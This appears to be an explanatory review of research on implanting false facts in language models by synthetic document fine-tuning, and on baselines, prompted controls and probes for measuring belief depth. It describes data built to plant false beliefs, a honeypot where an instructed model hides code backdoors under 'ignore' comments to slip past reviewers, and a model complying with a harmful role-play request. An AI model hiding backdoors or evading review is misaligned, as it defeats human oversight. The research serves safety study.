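# Controls, baselines and scoring for measuring how deeply language models believe implanted facts

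## What does it mean to measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact?

A large language model learns most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Researchers can later implant a fact by choosing a claim, usually a false one, and training the model further until it answers as though the claim were true. Measuring how deeply the model believes an implanted fact means finding out whether it treats the claim like the rest of its knowledge or only repeats it when asked.

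AI safety researchers have several reasons to implant false beliefs in models. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, proposed replacing a model's knowledge of dangerous topics with harmless errors, and misleading a misaligned model about the security around it so that it is easier to monitor. They also considered using false beliefs in honeypots, situations that lead a misaligned model to give itself away, and in "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, add the case of a model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested. A false belief that no test is under way would remove that cue, but only if the model keeps the belief when it thinks the matter over.

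### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The main technique for implanting a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which further trains a model on machine-written documents that treat the fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method from Wang and colleagues and is the fullest study so far of how deep the resulting beliefs go. One of its example claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

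Researchers start with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the implanted fact is true. In the cake world, professionals also use frozen butter and put a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract in the batter. The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, because a false sentence on its own leaves too many questions unanswered. For example, a universe context for the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. Researchers also prepare a matching context that describes the real world, where cakes are baked at 350°F and made with room-temperature butter, and the tests use both.

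Next, a language model writes the documents. It lists kinds of text that might mention the fact (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), develops specific ideas for each kind, and then drafts, criticises and revises the documents. They average about 500 tokens (word pieces), so the standard set of 40,000 documents contains about 20 million. Slocum and colleagues put the cost at about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model.

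Slocum and colleagues varied the documents by changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. Greater variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirect reasoning. Consistency with the universe context also helped, while realism mattered much less. Even documents that opened with a warning that they were false implanted the more plausible facts about as well as documents without one.

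Before training, the researchers put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and mask it, so the model isn't trained to predict the tag itself. They also mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both steps reduce salience, which is how readily a model brings up the implanted fact where it isn't relevant. A model trained only on documents about cake learns to expect cake in unrelated contexts too. With the tag in place, the model can learn the content but link the habit of bringing it up to the tag, which ordinary users never type. Slocum and colleagues give an example of the problem involving a false account of clinical trials for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, in which the model mentions Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The two steps make such intrusions less common, but the final models still raise their implanted topics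 somewhat more often than the original model does.

In the last step, fine-tuning, the model trains on the 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages by predicting each next token, as in pretraining. The method uses LoRA, a common technique that saves resources by updating only a small set of added weights. Because the corpus contains documents rather than conversations, when the trained model later tells a user to set the oven to 450°F, it is using the claim in a format that this training never covered. That is already weak evidence of something beyond rote repetition.

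### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Wang and colleagues loosely define believing a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". Sutradhar and Roger likewise say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like knowledge the same model gained from ordinary training. These researchers do not try to answer the open question of whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense.

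This avoids many philosophical questions, but the practical difficulty remains. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which describes an attempt to replicate part of Wang and colleagues' work, points out that models have no crisp beliefs to look up. They have a collection of belief-like tendencies, which can be inconsistent with one another. Researchers who implant a fact know what the documents claimed, but they still have to establish what the model made of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this is essentially the same problem as checking any other belief in any model. The model may be playing a role, or it may hold to the claim in one setting but not in another.

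Slocum and colleagues therefore split belief depth into three parts and test each separately.

**Generality** is whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that don't mention it. In one test, the researchers ask for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation of an unknown quantity from a chain of assumptions. For the cake fact, they ask the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that has absorbed the claim should reason from 450°F without being reminded of it. In other tests, they ask for code to run a smart oven or for advice on safety rules in a commercial kitchen.

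**Robustness** is whether the belief survives scrutiny and challenge. In the debate test, a second language model spends four turns arguing against the implanted fact and pointing out contradictions it causes. This gives a trained model that was only being agreeable repeated chances to back down. Some of the SDF models argued back, citing supporting details from their universe contexts.

**Internal representation** concerns the numerical activations inside the model as it processes a statement. These matter because training might teach a model to act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. Slocum and colleagues examined them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones by their activations. They trained the probe on 200 true and false statements about the categories real entities belong to, such as whether a named airline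 is a company, then applied it to pairs of statements about the implanted fact. A pair counts in favor of the implanted fact only if the probe classifies the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false.

### The facts and the questions

A false law of gravity contradicts much of what the model has read, unlike a false claim about an obscure event. Wang and colleagues sorted their claims into three groups by plausibility, and Slocum and colleagues added a fourth, subtle falsehoods. Two of the groups depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

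| Category | What the claim contradicts | Example | Facts in the main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, though the claim sounds plausible | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | 5 |
| BKC (before knowledge cutoff) | Reports of a recent event in the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf league in 2022 | 5 |
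| AKC (after knowledge cutoff) | Nothing in the training data | Syria's Assad regime swiftly crushed an uprising in December 2024 | 5 |

The cake claim is among the egregious ones. The researchers assigned the categories by rule of thumb, but they also checked how well a fact's prior plausibility predicts the success of SDF. The original model's ratings of each claim from 1 to 10 predicted success fairly weakly. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in two-option questions was a better predictor, accounting for around 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests.

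Three question formats recur throughout this research. They come from Wang and colleagues, who generated the questions automatically from each pair of universe contexts.

- **Open-Ended Belief** puts a free-form question about the fact to the model. As an invented illustration, the question might be how to set the oven for a sponge cake. A judge, which is a second language model, then labels the answer as siding with the implanted fact, siding with the truth, or ambiguous.
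- **MCQ Distinguish** offers two options, one matching the implanted fact and one the truth. An item on gravity gives the inverse square and inverse cube formulas and asks for a single letter in reply.
- **Context Comparison** shows the model both universe contexts in full and asks it to reason about which is more likely to be true. Wang and colleagues called it Generative Distinguish.

They also used MCQ Knowledge, a four-option quiz on the details of the implanted story. The later study left this quiz out of its standard set.

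The formats differ in how much they help the model towards the truth. An open question about baking contains no hint that anything is wrong. Context Comparison shows the model the true account, points out the conflict and gives it room to reason, and Wang and colleagues considered it their most stringent test. Results can differ sharply between formats. After they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve a physics problem but identified it as false when shown both accounts side by side.

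Which of these results matters depends on the use. In a honeypot experiment, Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide backdoors in code and implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code beneath an "ignore" comment. The model almost never sided with the claim on Context Comparison, but it still sometimes wrote these comments when hiding backdoors, which could have exposed it. A fairly shallow belief was therefore enough for the honeypot. In a deployed agent that reads widely and reasons at length, a belief would have to withstand much more.

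### The main study

For the main comparison, Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant each of the 24 facts in a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. They compared each SDF model with three others: the unmodified model, the same model with the fact supplied only in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and a model whose weights they had edited directly with AlphaEdit. For the tests of extended reasoning, they instead used six of the facts and a different model, Qwen3-32B. For a stricter kind of probe, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

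They concluded that SDF often produces beliefs that pass all three kinds of test, but that beliefs in egregious facts stay fragile under scrutiny and look different from genuine knowledge inside the model. However, the categories are small. In a category of five facts, one fact going from complete failure to complete success raises the average by 20 percentage points. The spread across facts, which the paper shows with error bars, is therefore as important as the averages.

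Sutradhar and Roger later reused the framework's three parts and four categories for a different aim, which was to train a single model to believe whatever fact its prompt contains. They built a bank of roughly ten thousand false facts for the training.

### Why a raw score says little

Most of these tests yield an implanted belief rate, the share of graded answers that agree with the implanted fact. If a trained model scored 80%, for example, that alone would not show firm belief, because an unmodified model might score nearly as high. Slocum and colleagues found such high starting rates on AKC facts. They had picked newsworthy real events, which tended to be surprising, so the false versions in which those events never happened looked more plausible from the outset. A model that is only pretending might score even higher. In *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*,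 a model told to pretend that a false claim was true scored 100% on all four of the original formats.

The figure also depends on the grader and the grading rule. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether an answer showed belief or just went along with the question's wording. Sutradhar and Roger use a stricter rule for their headline measure, the belief rate, which counts only answers that act on the fact and never name the prompt as their source. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable to those of the earlier study.

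The implanted belief rate also depends on which answers are excluded. Slocum and colleagues discard a response to an Open-Ended Belief question if the judge finds it ambiguous. Like Wang and colleagues, they also exclude refusals when scoring open questions about recent events. Continuing the illustration, suppose that of 100 answers about cakes, 40 support 450°F, 10 support 350°F, and the judge finds 50 ambiguous. The implanted belief rate is then 80% if only the clear answers are counted, and 40% if all 100 are.

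## How much of the score would an unmodified model get?

Two implanted facts can finish with the same score after very different amounts of change. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, used SDF to implant three false claims in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It used a probe to estimate how true each claim looked inside the model, from 0 to 1. After training, the claim that arithmetic gives different results in different places had risen from 0.40 to 0.94, and the claim that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 had risen from 0.85 to 0.94. The false cake recipe reached only 0.47, but it started at 0.09, so its score rose about four times as much as the dwarf planet claim's.

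The baseline scores come from the unmodified model, with no training on the fact and no mention of it in the prompt. Researchers ask it the same questions and grade its answers the same way. Any agreement with the false claim must come from something other than implantation.

### What the comparison controls for

One such source is prior plausibility. A model may side with a false claim because the claim seems likely, as with the dwarf planet.

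The wording of a question can also raise an unmodified model's score. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels related to the Fibonacci sequence. In one of their tasks, a user wants help with a trading algorithm and mentions that retail traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. The model edited with AlphaEdit built an alert system around Fibonacci levels, which the user's remark had practically suggested, although the researchers present its answer as an example of *not* using the implanted fact. Some questions go further and presuppose the fact. Sutradhar and Roger made up a "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem", under which central banks should raise interest rates when prices fall, and in one of their tasks the user requests talking points on how the theorem should guide rate decisions. A model that has never seen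 the theorem might still write them as if it were real.

The third source is measurement error. When Slocum and colleagues applied their truth probes to short chat exchanges instead of multiple-choice questions, the probe scores indicated moderate belief in the SDF models. But the unmodified model, which had no implanted facts, also scored high, so the researchers suspected that the probes worked less well on chats. Scoring the unmodified model can also reveal whether a judge overestimates belief. A low score doesn't fully rule out judge error, however, because the judge might still misgrade answers that only trained models give, such as confident ones full of invented detail.

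A paper's baseline model may have been shown the false fact, so it is important to check. In most of Sutradhar and Roger's results, the "original model" has the false fact in its prompt, so this report counts it as a prompted model. Its belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions is therefore not the score of a model that has never seen the false fact.

They did use a model without the fact to choose a learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the weights. They wanted one model that would believe a fact when its prompt contained it and otherwise behave normally. After 64 steps, all three learning rates they tried worked equally well with the fact in the prompt. Without it, the two higher rates made the model assert the false claims more often than the untrained model did, so they chose the lowest rate, which kept the model at the untrained level.

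### Measuring plausibility before training

Slocum and colleagues tried two ways of measuring how plausible each of their 24 facts was to the original model. In one, they asked the model to rate the claim from 1 (inconceivable) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). In the other, they gave it the two-option MCQ Distinguish questions and recorded the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the false option, averaged over the questions for each fact. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to see how well each measure predicted the SDF model's scores.

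The log-probabilities predicted those scores much better than the self-ratings did, with r² (the share of variation explained) near 0.6 on most tests. One likely reason is that probabilities contain information that the model's final choice does not. Hypothetically, a model might always pick the true option for two facts, but give the false option a probability of 20% for one and 0.1% for the other. Its answers would be identical, but the first falsehood would probably be much easier to implant.

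The r² may partly reflect high starting scores carrying over, because the outcome is the final score rather than the change from the starting score. MCQ Distinguish is also one of the researchers' own belief tests, so the predictor and the outcome are not fully separate.

The LessWrong study measured change directly and found a different pattern. It tracked statements that an implanted fact should make more likely, along with their negations. One such statement was that schools updated their science curricula after the discovery of the dwarf planet. Statements that started low rose the most, and those that started high fell the most. The rank correlation between starting point and change averaged −0.67 for the expected consequences and −0.39 for the negations. Some of this is unavoidable because a statement near 0 has little room to fall. But unrelated control statements showed no such trend,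 so limited room to move is probably not the whole explanation. The two studies are compatible, since a plausible fact tends to finish higher even though an implausible one can move further.

Researchers can also remove plausible claims beforehand. For an extra test, Sutradhar and Roger took 300 candidate claims from each of two public datasets, kept those that the original Qwen3-8B rejected when nothing in the prompt supported them, and chose 25 clearly false ones from each dataset. This selection keeps the starting score low, but the results apply only to claims the model already disbelieves.

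### The facts dated after the cutoff

Plausibility matters most for the AKC facts. The unmodified model's answers already agreed with many of the false versions. According to Slocum and colleagues, these are versions in which surprising real events never happened. Because the model started with such a high score, a high score after training is weak evidence that SDF had any effect.

There is a further problem with this category. The paper's appendix lists five AKC facts, and two of them fit the explanation. In one, the Assad regime crushes the uprising that in reality overthrew it, and in the other, President Trump abandons his April 2025 tariffs before any take effect. The other three entries, as printed, say that a newsworthy event *did* happen:

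- Attackers killed or injured Minnesota lawmakers, including Melissa Hortman and John Hoffman, on June 14, 2025.
- Physicists at Aalto University in Finland announced a new quantum theory of gravity in May 2025.
- Turkish police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on March 15, 2025.

The Minnesota attacks were real. Aalto physicists did publish such a theory that spring, though calling it a revolutionary breakthrough is questionable. Police did detain İmamoğlu, but on March 19.

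Perhaps the appendix lists the true versions of these three facts by mistake, and the researchers trained the models on accounts in which the events never happened. The high starting score fits this reading, because a model with no knowledge of 2025 has little reason to expect an attack on two particular state legislators and would probably choose an account in which nothing happened.

If the researchers instead implanted the entries as printed, most of the category tests whether a model can learn roughly accurate news. It would also be unremarkable that all the AKC facts passed as true statements in the study's stricter probing test, since most of them would be true. It is unclear from the paper which version the researchers implanted. Until someone checks the training documents, the AKC results are weak evidence about false beliefs, and conclusions should rest on the other three categories.

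### Evidence that would sway any model

An SDF model that gives up its implanted fact under pressure in a robustness test seems to have believed it only shallowly, unless the same pressure would also dislodge knowledge from ordinary training. This can be checked by applying the same pressure to facts the unmodified model already knows.

Slocum and colleagues asked a mock AI agent an open question about the implanted fact and wrote the beginning of its answer, in which it had already run a web search. The search returned the true universe context, such as an account of how bakers use 350°F. This substantially reduced the SDF models' belief in the implanted facts.

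They then reversed the test by giving the unmodified model a search result containing the false universe context, which contradicted what it had learned in pretraining. For most types of fact, the model adopted the falsehood about as readily as the SDF models had returned to the truth. The researchers concluded that models are highly sensitive to authoritative text in their context, whether that text is true or false. An SDF model that changes its answer after reading a search result is therefore treating the implanted fact much as it would treat genuine knowledge.

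The reversal makes this a useful control. If the researchers had shown the unmodified model the *true* search result, it would only have had to repeat a fact it had already learned. Likewise, in the debate test, where a second model argues against the implanted fact, a fair comparison would have the opponent argue against a true belief of the unmodified model, with equal skill and persistence.

The effect of contrary information also depended on its source. It was weakest when the information was in the system prompt and strongest when an agent found it in a web document. When the information came from a user, the effect grew with the confidence and authority of the message. Contrary information from any of these sources had more effect than telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs or pointing out contradictions.

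The control changes what we can conclude from the result about belief depth, but not the practical risk. An agent that can search the web may come across the truth and act on it, however deeply it held the false belief. Slocum and colleagues advise keeping deployed SDF models away from detailed contradictory evidence.

### Salience

Salience is how readily a model brings up the implanted fact where it isn't relevant. It can rise whether or not the model believes the fact, and it can inflate scores on tests of generality, which give credit when a model uses the fact without a reminder.

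In one published example, Slocum and colleagues asked the SDF model with the Fibonacci belief to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The model cited the implanted research as a reason such programmes had grown. It then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students by $64,350 in tuition, and none of these numbers depended on the Fibonacci claim. It is hard to tell from this answer whether the model had worked the claim into its understanding of the field or had just become inclined to mention it.

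To measure salience, researchers ask questions that do not call for the implanted fact and compare the trained model's answers with the unmodified model's. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of question. For the false account of the ALS drug Relyvrio, some were close to the topic, such as how the US drug regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases. Others were only distantly related, such as what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. The rest were unrelated but contained words that might trigger the topic, such as a request for help with committee and voting scenes in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The researchers counted any mention of Relyvrio or the vote on its approval, even if what the model said was true.

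Models trained only on synthetic documents mentioned the documents' topics much more often than the unmodified model did. Mixing in ordinary web text made these mentions less frequent. Starting each document with a short tag, called the masked prefix, reduced them further by giving the model a cue for when the topic will come up.

Both parts of the recipe mattered. Without the web text, salience rose again. When the researchers trained the model to also predict the prefix, instead of masking it, the implanted beliefs weakened, especially on Context Comparison and questions about the fact's consequences. Cutting the synthetic documents from 40,000 to 8,000 also greatly reduced salience, but it weakened the beliefs too.

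A model can also seem to admit that an implanted fact is false when the fact is merely salient. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been trained on some false information and asked what it was. Models trained without web text or the prefix sometimes named the implanted fact, but they did so at similar rates when told that the information was true. Their answers evidently reflected the fact's salience rather than a judgment that it was false. The masked prefix almost entirely removed the models' ability to name the fact when asked once, although a second model could often help them find it over a four-turn conversation.

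When asked for "surprising beliefs", the models also stated the implanted fact in many cases. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, so the models had probably learned to associate the fact with surprise. That association, too, comes from how the documents were written and is not necessarily a sign of doubt.

The same bias shows up in a model's activations, even when it reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in activations that simple tools can reveal. Slocum and colleagues tested this by running the original and SDF versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text. They averaged the difference between the two versions' activations and translated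 it into words, many of which concerned the implanted fact. When they pushed the SDF model's activations further in the direction of that difference, it produced text resembling its training documents. A difference in activations between an SDF model and the unmodified model may therefore reflect the subject of the training rather than a change in what the model treats as true.

### Models trained on something else

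The unmodified model is a limited control because it has had no extra training. An SDF model differs from it both in the false fact and in having trained for thousands of steps on new text. Any long fine-tuning run could change how the model writes, how it represents truth or how readily it accepts unfamiliar claims. To separate these effects from those of the implanted fact, researchers need a model that has had a similar amount of training on other material.

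The LessWrong study, a small example, tested whether learning one falsehood makes a model distinguish less clearly between true and false statements in general. The author had a language model generate 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*, checked them by hand, and used a probe to estimate how strongly the model under test represented each one as true. Alongside the three SDF models, the author trained three control versions of Llama 3 8B on travel-booking dialogues, general assistant conversations and maths problems.

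| Training material | Examples | Average for true statements | Average for false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False cake recipe | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False rules of mathematics | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
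| Assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Maths problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The gap shrank after training on each false fact and stayed about the same after both sets of conversations. The author concluded that false facts in particular make truth and falsehood harder to separate. The effect remained when the author fitted new probes to the trained models, so outdated probes do not explain it.

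But the maths problems, which were not false, reduced the gap by 0.13, more than the false cake recipe did. The author suggests that the change of subject was responsible. The same could be true of the SDF documents, which also differ from ordinary conversation in subject and format. The amount of training may matter as well as the content. In the 8B model, the gap shrank by 0.10 with 40,000 documents and by 0.21 with 80,000, though the 3B model showed no such pattern. The controls show that fine-tuning need not blur truth and falsehood, but not that falsehood was the cause. The natural comparison for that would be true facts taught through the same kind of documents.

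The gap also narrowed for different reasons in the two model sizes. In the 8B model, it narrowed mainly because true statements looked less true. In the 3B model, true statements held steady and false ones looked more true, rising from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18.

### Telling real things from invented ones

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether SDF has a related side effect, making a model too willing to accept that things exist. They took the test from work by Nutter and colleagues (2026) on grafting, a variant of SDF. In grafting, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes it, researchers train the base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, on the documents and then add the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. The paper compares the grafted model with both the unmodified assistant and an assistant trained directly on the documents.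 Researchers could also compare it with a base model that learns from the documents first and then goes through all of assistant training. These comparisons can separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the stage at which a model reads them.

Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether a named thing is real or fictional, began its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They averaged the result over three wordings and three system prompts. They paired 24 invented names with real things of the same type, such as the mineral orrenite with olivine and the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. Another 24 pairs matched well-known fictional things with real ones, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

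On the invented names, the original Qwen3-8B scored 0.938, while 25 SDF models, each trained on a single false fact, averaged 0.620. The probability they gave to an invented thing being real had risen from 0.008 to 0.343, but their confidence in real things had not fallen. On famous fiction, the SDF models still scored 0.925, against 0.992 for the original, so the damage was mostly to their judgment of names they had never seen. Three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no clear change in ability, so they would not have revealed the problem.

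Sutradhar and Roger's own method, which trains one model to believe whatever fact its prompt contains, did better, scoring 0.842 on the invented names. Their training mix also included some true facts and many ordinary questions with the original model's own answers, which may account for part of the advantage.

This matters for belief scores because many implanted facts come with invented people, theorems and institutions. A model that has become more willing to treat unfamiliar names as real may accept such facts partly for that reason. We can use an SDF model trained on a *different* false fact to estimate the size of this general effect, because it has had the same kind of training.

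Sutradhar and Roger made a comparison of this kind with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's activations into words it is inclined to produce. They showed each model a false statement and counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false" or "wrong". The unmodified model averaged 0.534. SDF models averaged 0.006 on the fact they had learned and 0.324 on facts implanted in other SDF models. About two-fifths of the drop therefore also appeared for facts the models had never learned, and the other three-fifths depended on having learned the particular fact. Someone comparing only with the unmodified model would have counted the whole drop as belief in the implanted fact.

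## Why compare with a model that is only told the fact in its prompt?

A model can act on a false claim without any new training. If its system prompt describes a world where professionals bake cakes at 450°F, the original model may well write 450°F into the code for a smart oven. Its weights haven't changed, and without the prompt it will go back to 350°F. If the prompted model can pass a belief test while its weights still encode the correct temperature, then an SDF model passing the same test doesn't by itself show that it believes the false claim.

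The unmodified model can't reveal this problem, because it only shows how often a model agrees with the claim without being told it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* treats any high score from a prompted model as a false positive that counts against the test, no matter how well SDF does on it.

The argument assumes that the prompted model doesn't really believe the claim. That is reasonable for the cake recipe, which conflicts with a lot of training data. It is less obvious for AKC facts, which describe events after the training cutoff. The weights contain no account of these events, so a model that accepts the prompt's version has no conflicting knowledge to set aside.

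### Giving the prompt a fair chance

SDF would look impressive compared with a weak prompt. The wording of a claim may affect whether a model follows it or relies on its prior knowledge, and Du, Kümpel and colleagues, in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, set out 17 types of wording to test, which vary in form, evidence, certainty and tone. To avoid a weak prompt, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible. They scored the prompts on Context Comparison and used the best one in every test, which probably inflates the prompted model's Context Comparison score a little.

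They also tried three other ways of prompting:

- **Many-shot prompting** puts the universe context in the system prompt, followed by 20 questions with answers. Eight of the answers assert the implanted fact. The other 12 are truthful answers about unrelated facts, which discourage the model from becoming untruthful in general.
- **Pasting** puts the universe context in the system prompt and adds nothing else.
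- **Pretending** gives the model the universe context, says that it is false, and tells the model to answer as if it were true.

Pasting did worse than both many-shot prompting and the best of the 20 prompts. The paper's text ranks the best of the 20 first, but a caption says many-shot prompting raised the scores, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Even many-shot prompting did worse than SDF, especially on egregious facts.

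*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* shows how much scores depend on the prompt. The author told Llama 3.3 70B that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, though the sugar helps preserve it. When the system prompt stated the claim plainly, the model scored poorly on everything except MCQ Knowledge, the quiz that never offers the true answer.

The author then added ten worked examples, each with a false claim in a system prompt and an answer that went along with it. Examples based on common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, helped on open questions but did little for MCQ Distinguish. Blatant falsehoods, such as that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first US president, worked far better, and the prompted model beat the author's own SDF model on all four of the original formats. The author suspected that the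 examples amounted to an instruction to pretend, so the next test gave that instruction directly and produced the perfect scores described earlier.

The two studies got different results from challenging a model that was pretending. The honey model still scored at or near 100% when the author added a warning that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, or supplied the true fact. In Slocum and colleagues' version, the pretending model did well on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its beliefs. The difference may come from the wording, because their warning also tells the model to answer according to what it "actually" believes, which nearly cancels the instruction to pretend.

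### Tests that prompting also passes

Slocum and colleagues' three generality tests do not distinguish prompting from SDF. Prompted models and SDF models both used the implanted facts in downstream tasks (except the egregious facts), in questions about the facts' consequences and in Fermi estimates. Translating the open questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean made no difference to either kind of model.

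In one published example, a user asks whether a master's degree in finance should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The model trained on the Fibonacci claim with SDF and the model given the claim in its prompt both recommend the courses. Both cite the claim's invented discoverer, Elena Marconi, and a hedge fund's supposed 23% improvement in prediction accuracy. Their answers have the same five headings in the same order and match almost sentence for sentence. Such a close match is odd for two different models, and the paper does not explain it, so the example may exaggerate how alike the models are.

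The prompted model passes on a Fermi estimate of tuition revenue by doing little more than mentioning the Fibonacci research. It gives the research as one reason for the growth of programmes combining psychology and finance, then estimates about $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit never mentions the research and estimates $23.4 million. A prompted model always has the implanted claim in its prompt, so it can easily mention the claim even when no part of the estimate depends on it.

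Standard truth probes don't separate prompting from SDF either. Slocum and colleagues report that with both methods, the probe classifies the false statement as true and the true one as false on most facts outside the egregious category. Prompting may have this effect because it changes which answer counts as correct in the current conversation, and the probe detects that. A stricter probe, trained partly on implanted facts, belongs with the true-fact control.

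The generality tests can still show that SDF taught the model more than a stock phrase, because an SDF model is not given the fact in its prompt. It must retrieve the fact from its weights, often for a kind of task that its training documents never covered. But the tests cannot show that the model would stand by the claim if it had reason to doubt it.

### Tests that tell the two apart

The separation appears when a test gives the model a reason to drop the claim.

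| Test | Prompted model | SDF model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that it was trained on something false | Belief falls substantially | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique of a text that asserts the fact | Often rejects the fact | Usually misses the error, except with egregious facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often gives up the fact | Mostly keeps it, less reliably with egregious facts |
| Questions where a false answer causes harm | Low on subtle and BKC facts when told to pretend | Much higher on the same facts |

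One BKC fact concerns an August 2022 vote in Kansas. Voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed abortion protections, but in the implanted version it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false training, the prompted model corrected the earlier claim and answered that the amendment had been defeated. The SDF model repeated that it had passed and gave the invented margin.

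In the critique test, Slocum and colleagues showed each model an answer containing the false result, told it that another model with some false beliefs had written the answer, and asked what was wrong. The prompted model identified the result as false and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, a figure that was not in its prompt. The SDF model raised a muddled objection about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then agreed that the amendment had passed.

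Critique also shows the limits of SDF. For example, the gravity model identified the inverse cube law as false when it had to criticise a text that contained it. Context Comparison also does not favour SDF on egregious facts, because neither method scores highly on them.

The debates are harder to interpret. In the published Kansas debate, the prompted model eventually apologises and admits that its story is "indeed problematic", but it never says that the amendment failed. The SDF model compliments its opponent on several points but insists that the amendment passed. A model may also give way because it is easily persuaded in general. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied how six models respond to persuasion over several turns and found the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, extremely compliant. But both models in the Kansas comparison started from the same Llama 3.3 70B, so a general tendency to give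 in can't easily explain the whole difference between them.

### Making it harmful to pretend

A model that pretends to believe a false claim about honey does little harm. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* proposes choosing facts for which a false answer would be dangerous. Developers train models to avoid harm, so a model that is only playing along has a reason to stop.

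The test claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink, and the questions made clear that the user planned to drink it undiluted. No method scored well, and the highest score was 20%, from the model instructed to pretend. The SDF model's low scores on ordinary open questions suggest that it had not learned the claim properly. A commenter who had worked with SDF suspected that some of the documents failed to state the claim or contradicted it, and suggested using a claim that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with something else. For example, a model that believed uranium was lighter than air might say that jumping off a building on a uranium surfboard was safe.

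Slocum and colleagues' version worked better. They told the original model to pretend that each implanted fact was true, then put it and the SDF models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. On subtle and BKC facts, the pretending model sided with the falsehood much less often than the SDF models did, even though it had scored highly on a range of other tests.

But harm doesn't always stop role-play. The same author gave R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a long fictional scenario written for Claude, and R1 complied with a harmful request. It did so even when a tag in the prompt marked the scenario as fiction and it acknowledged this in its reasoning. A model that keeps giving the false answer when the stakes are high may therefore believe it, or may just have weak safeguards.

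### Is it easier to disown a prompt than training?

In some of these comparisons, the two models may behave differently for reasons other than depth of belief. If a researcher tells a prompted model to ignore what it was taught, it can disregard the claim in its prompt, and it may do so because it is following the newer instruction. An SDF model has no such text to disregard, so it may keep asserting the claim because it can't identify which of its beliefs was planted.

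Some of the evidence supports this. The more Slocum and colleagues told the models about the experiment, the more the prompted model's score fell, while the SDF models' scores changed only slightly. When they also gave SDF models the same fact in a system prompt, scores rose slightly for subtle and BKC facts but fell significantly for egregious ones. Stating an implausible claim openly may raise doubts that training alone does not.

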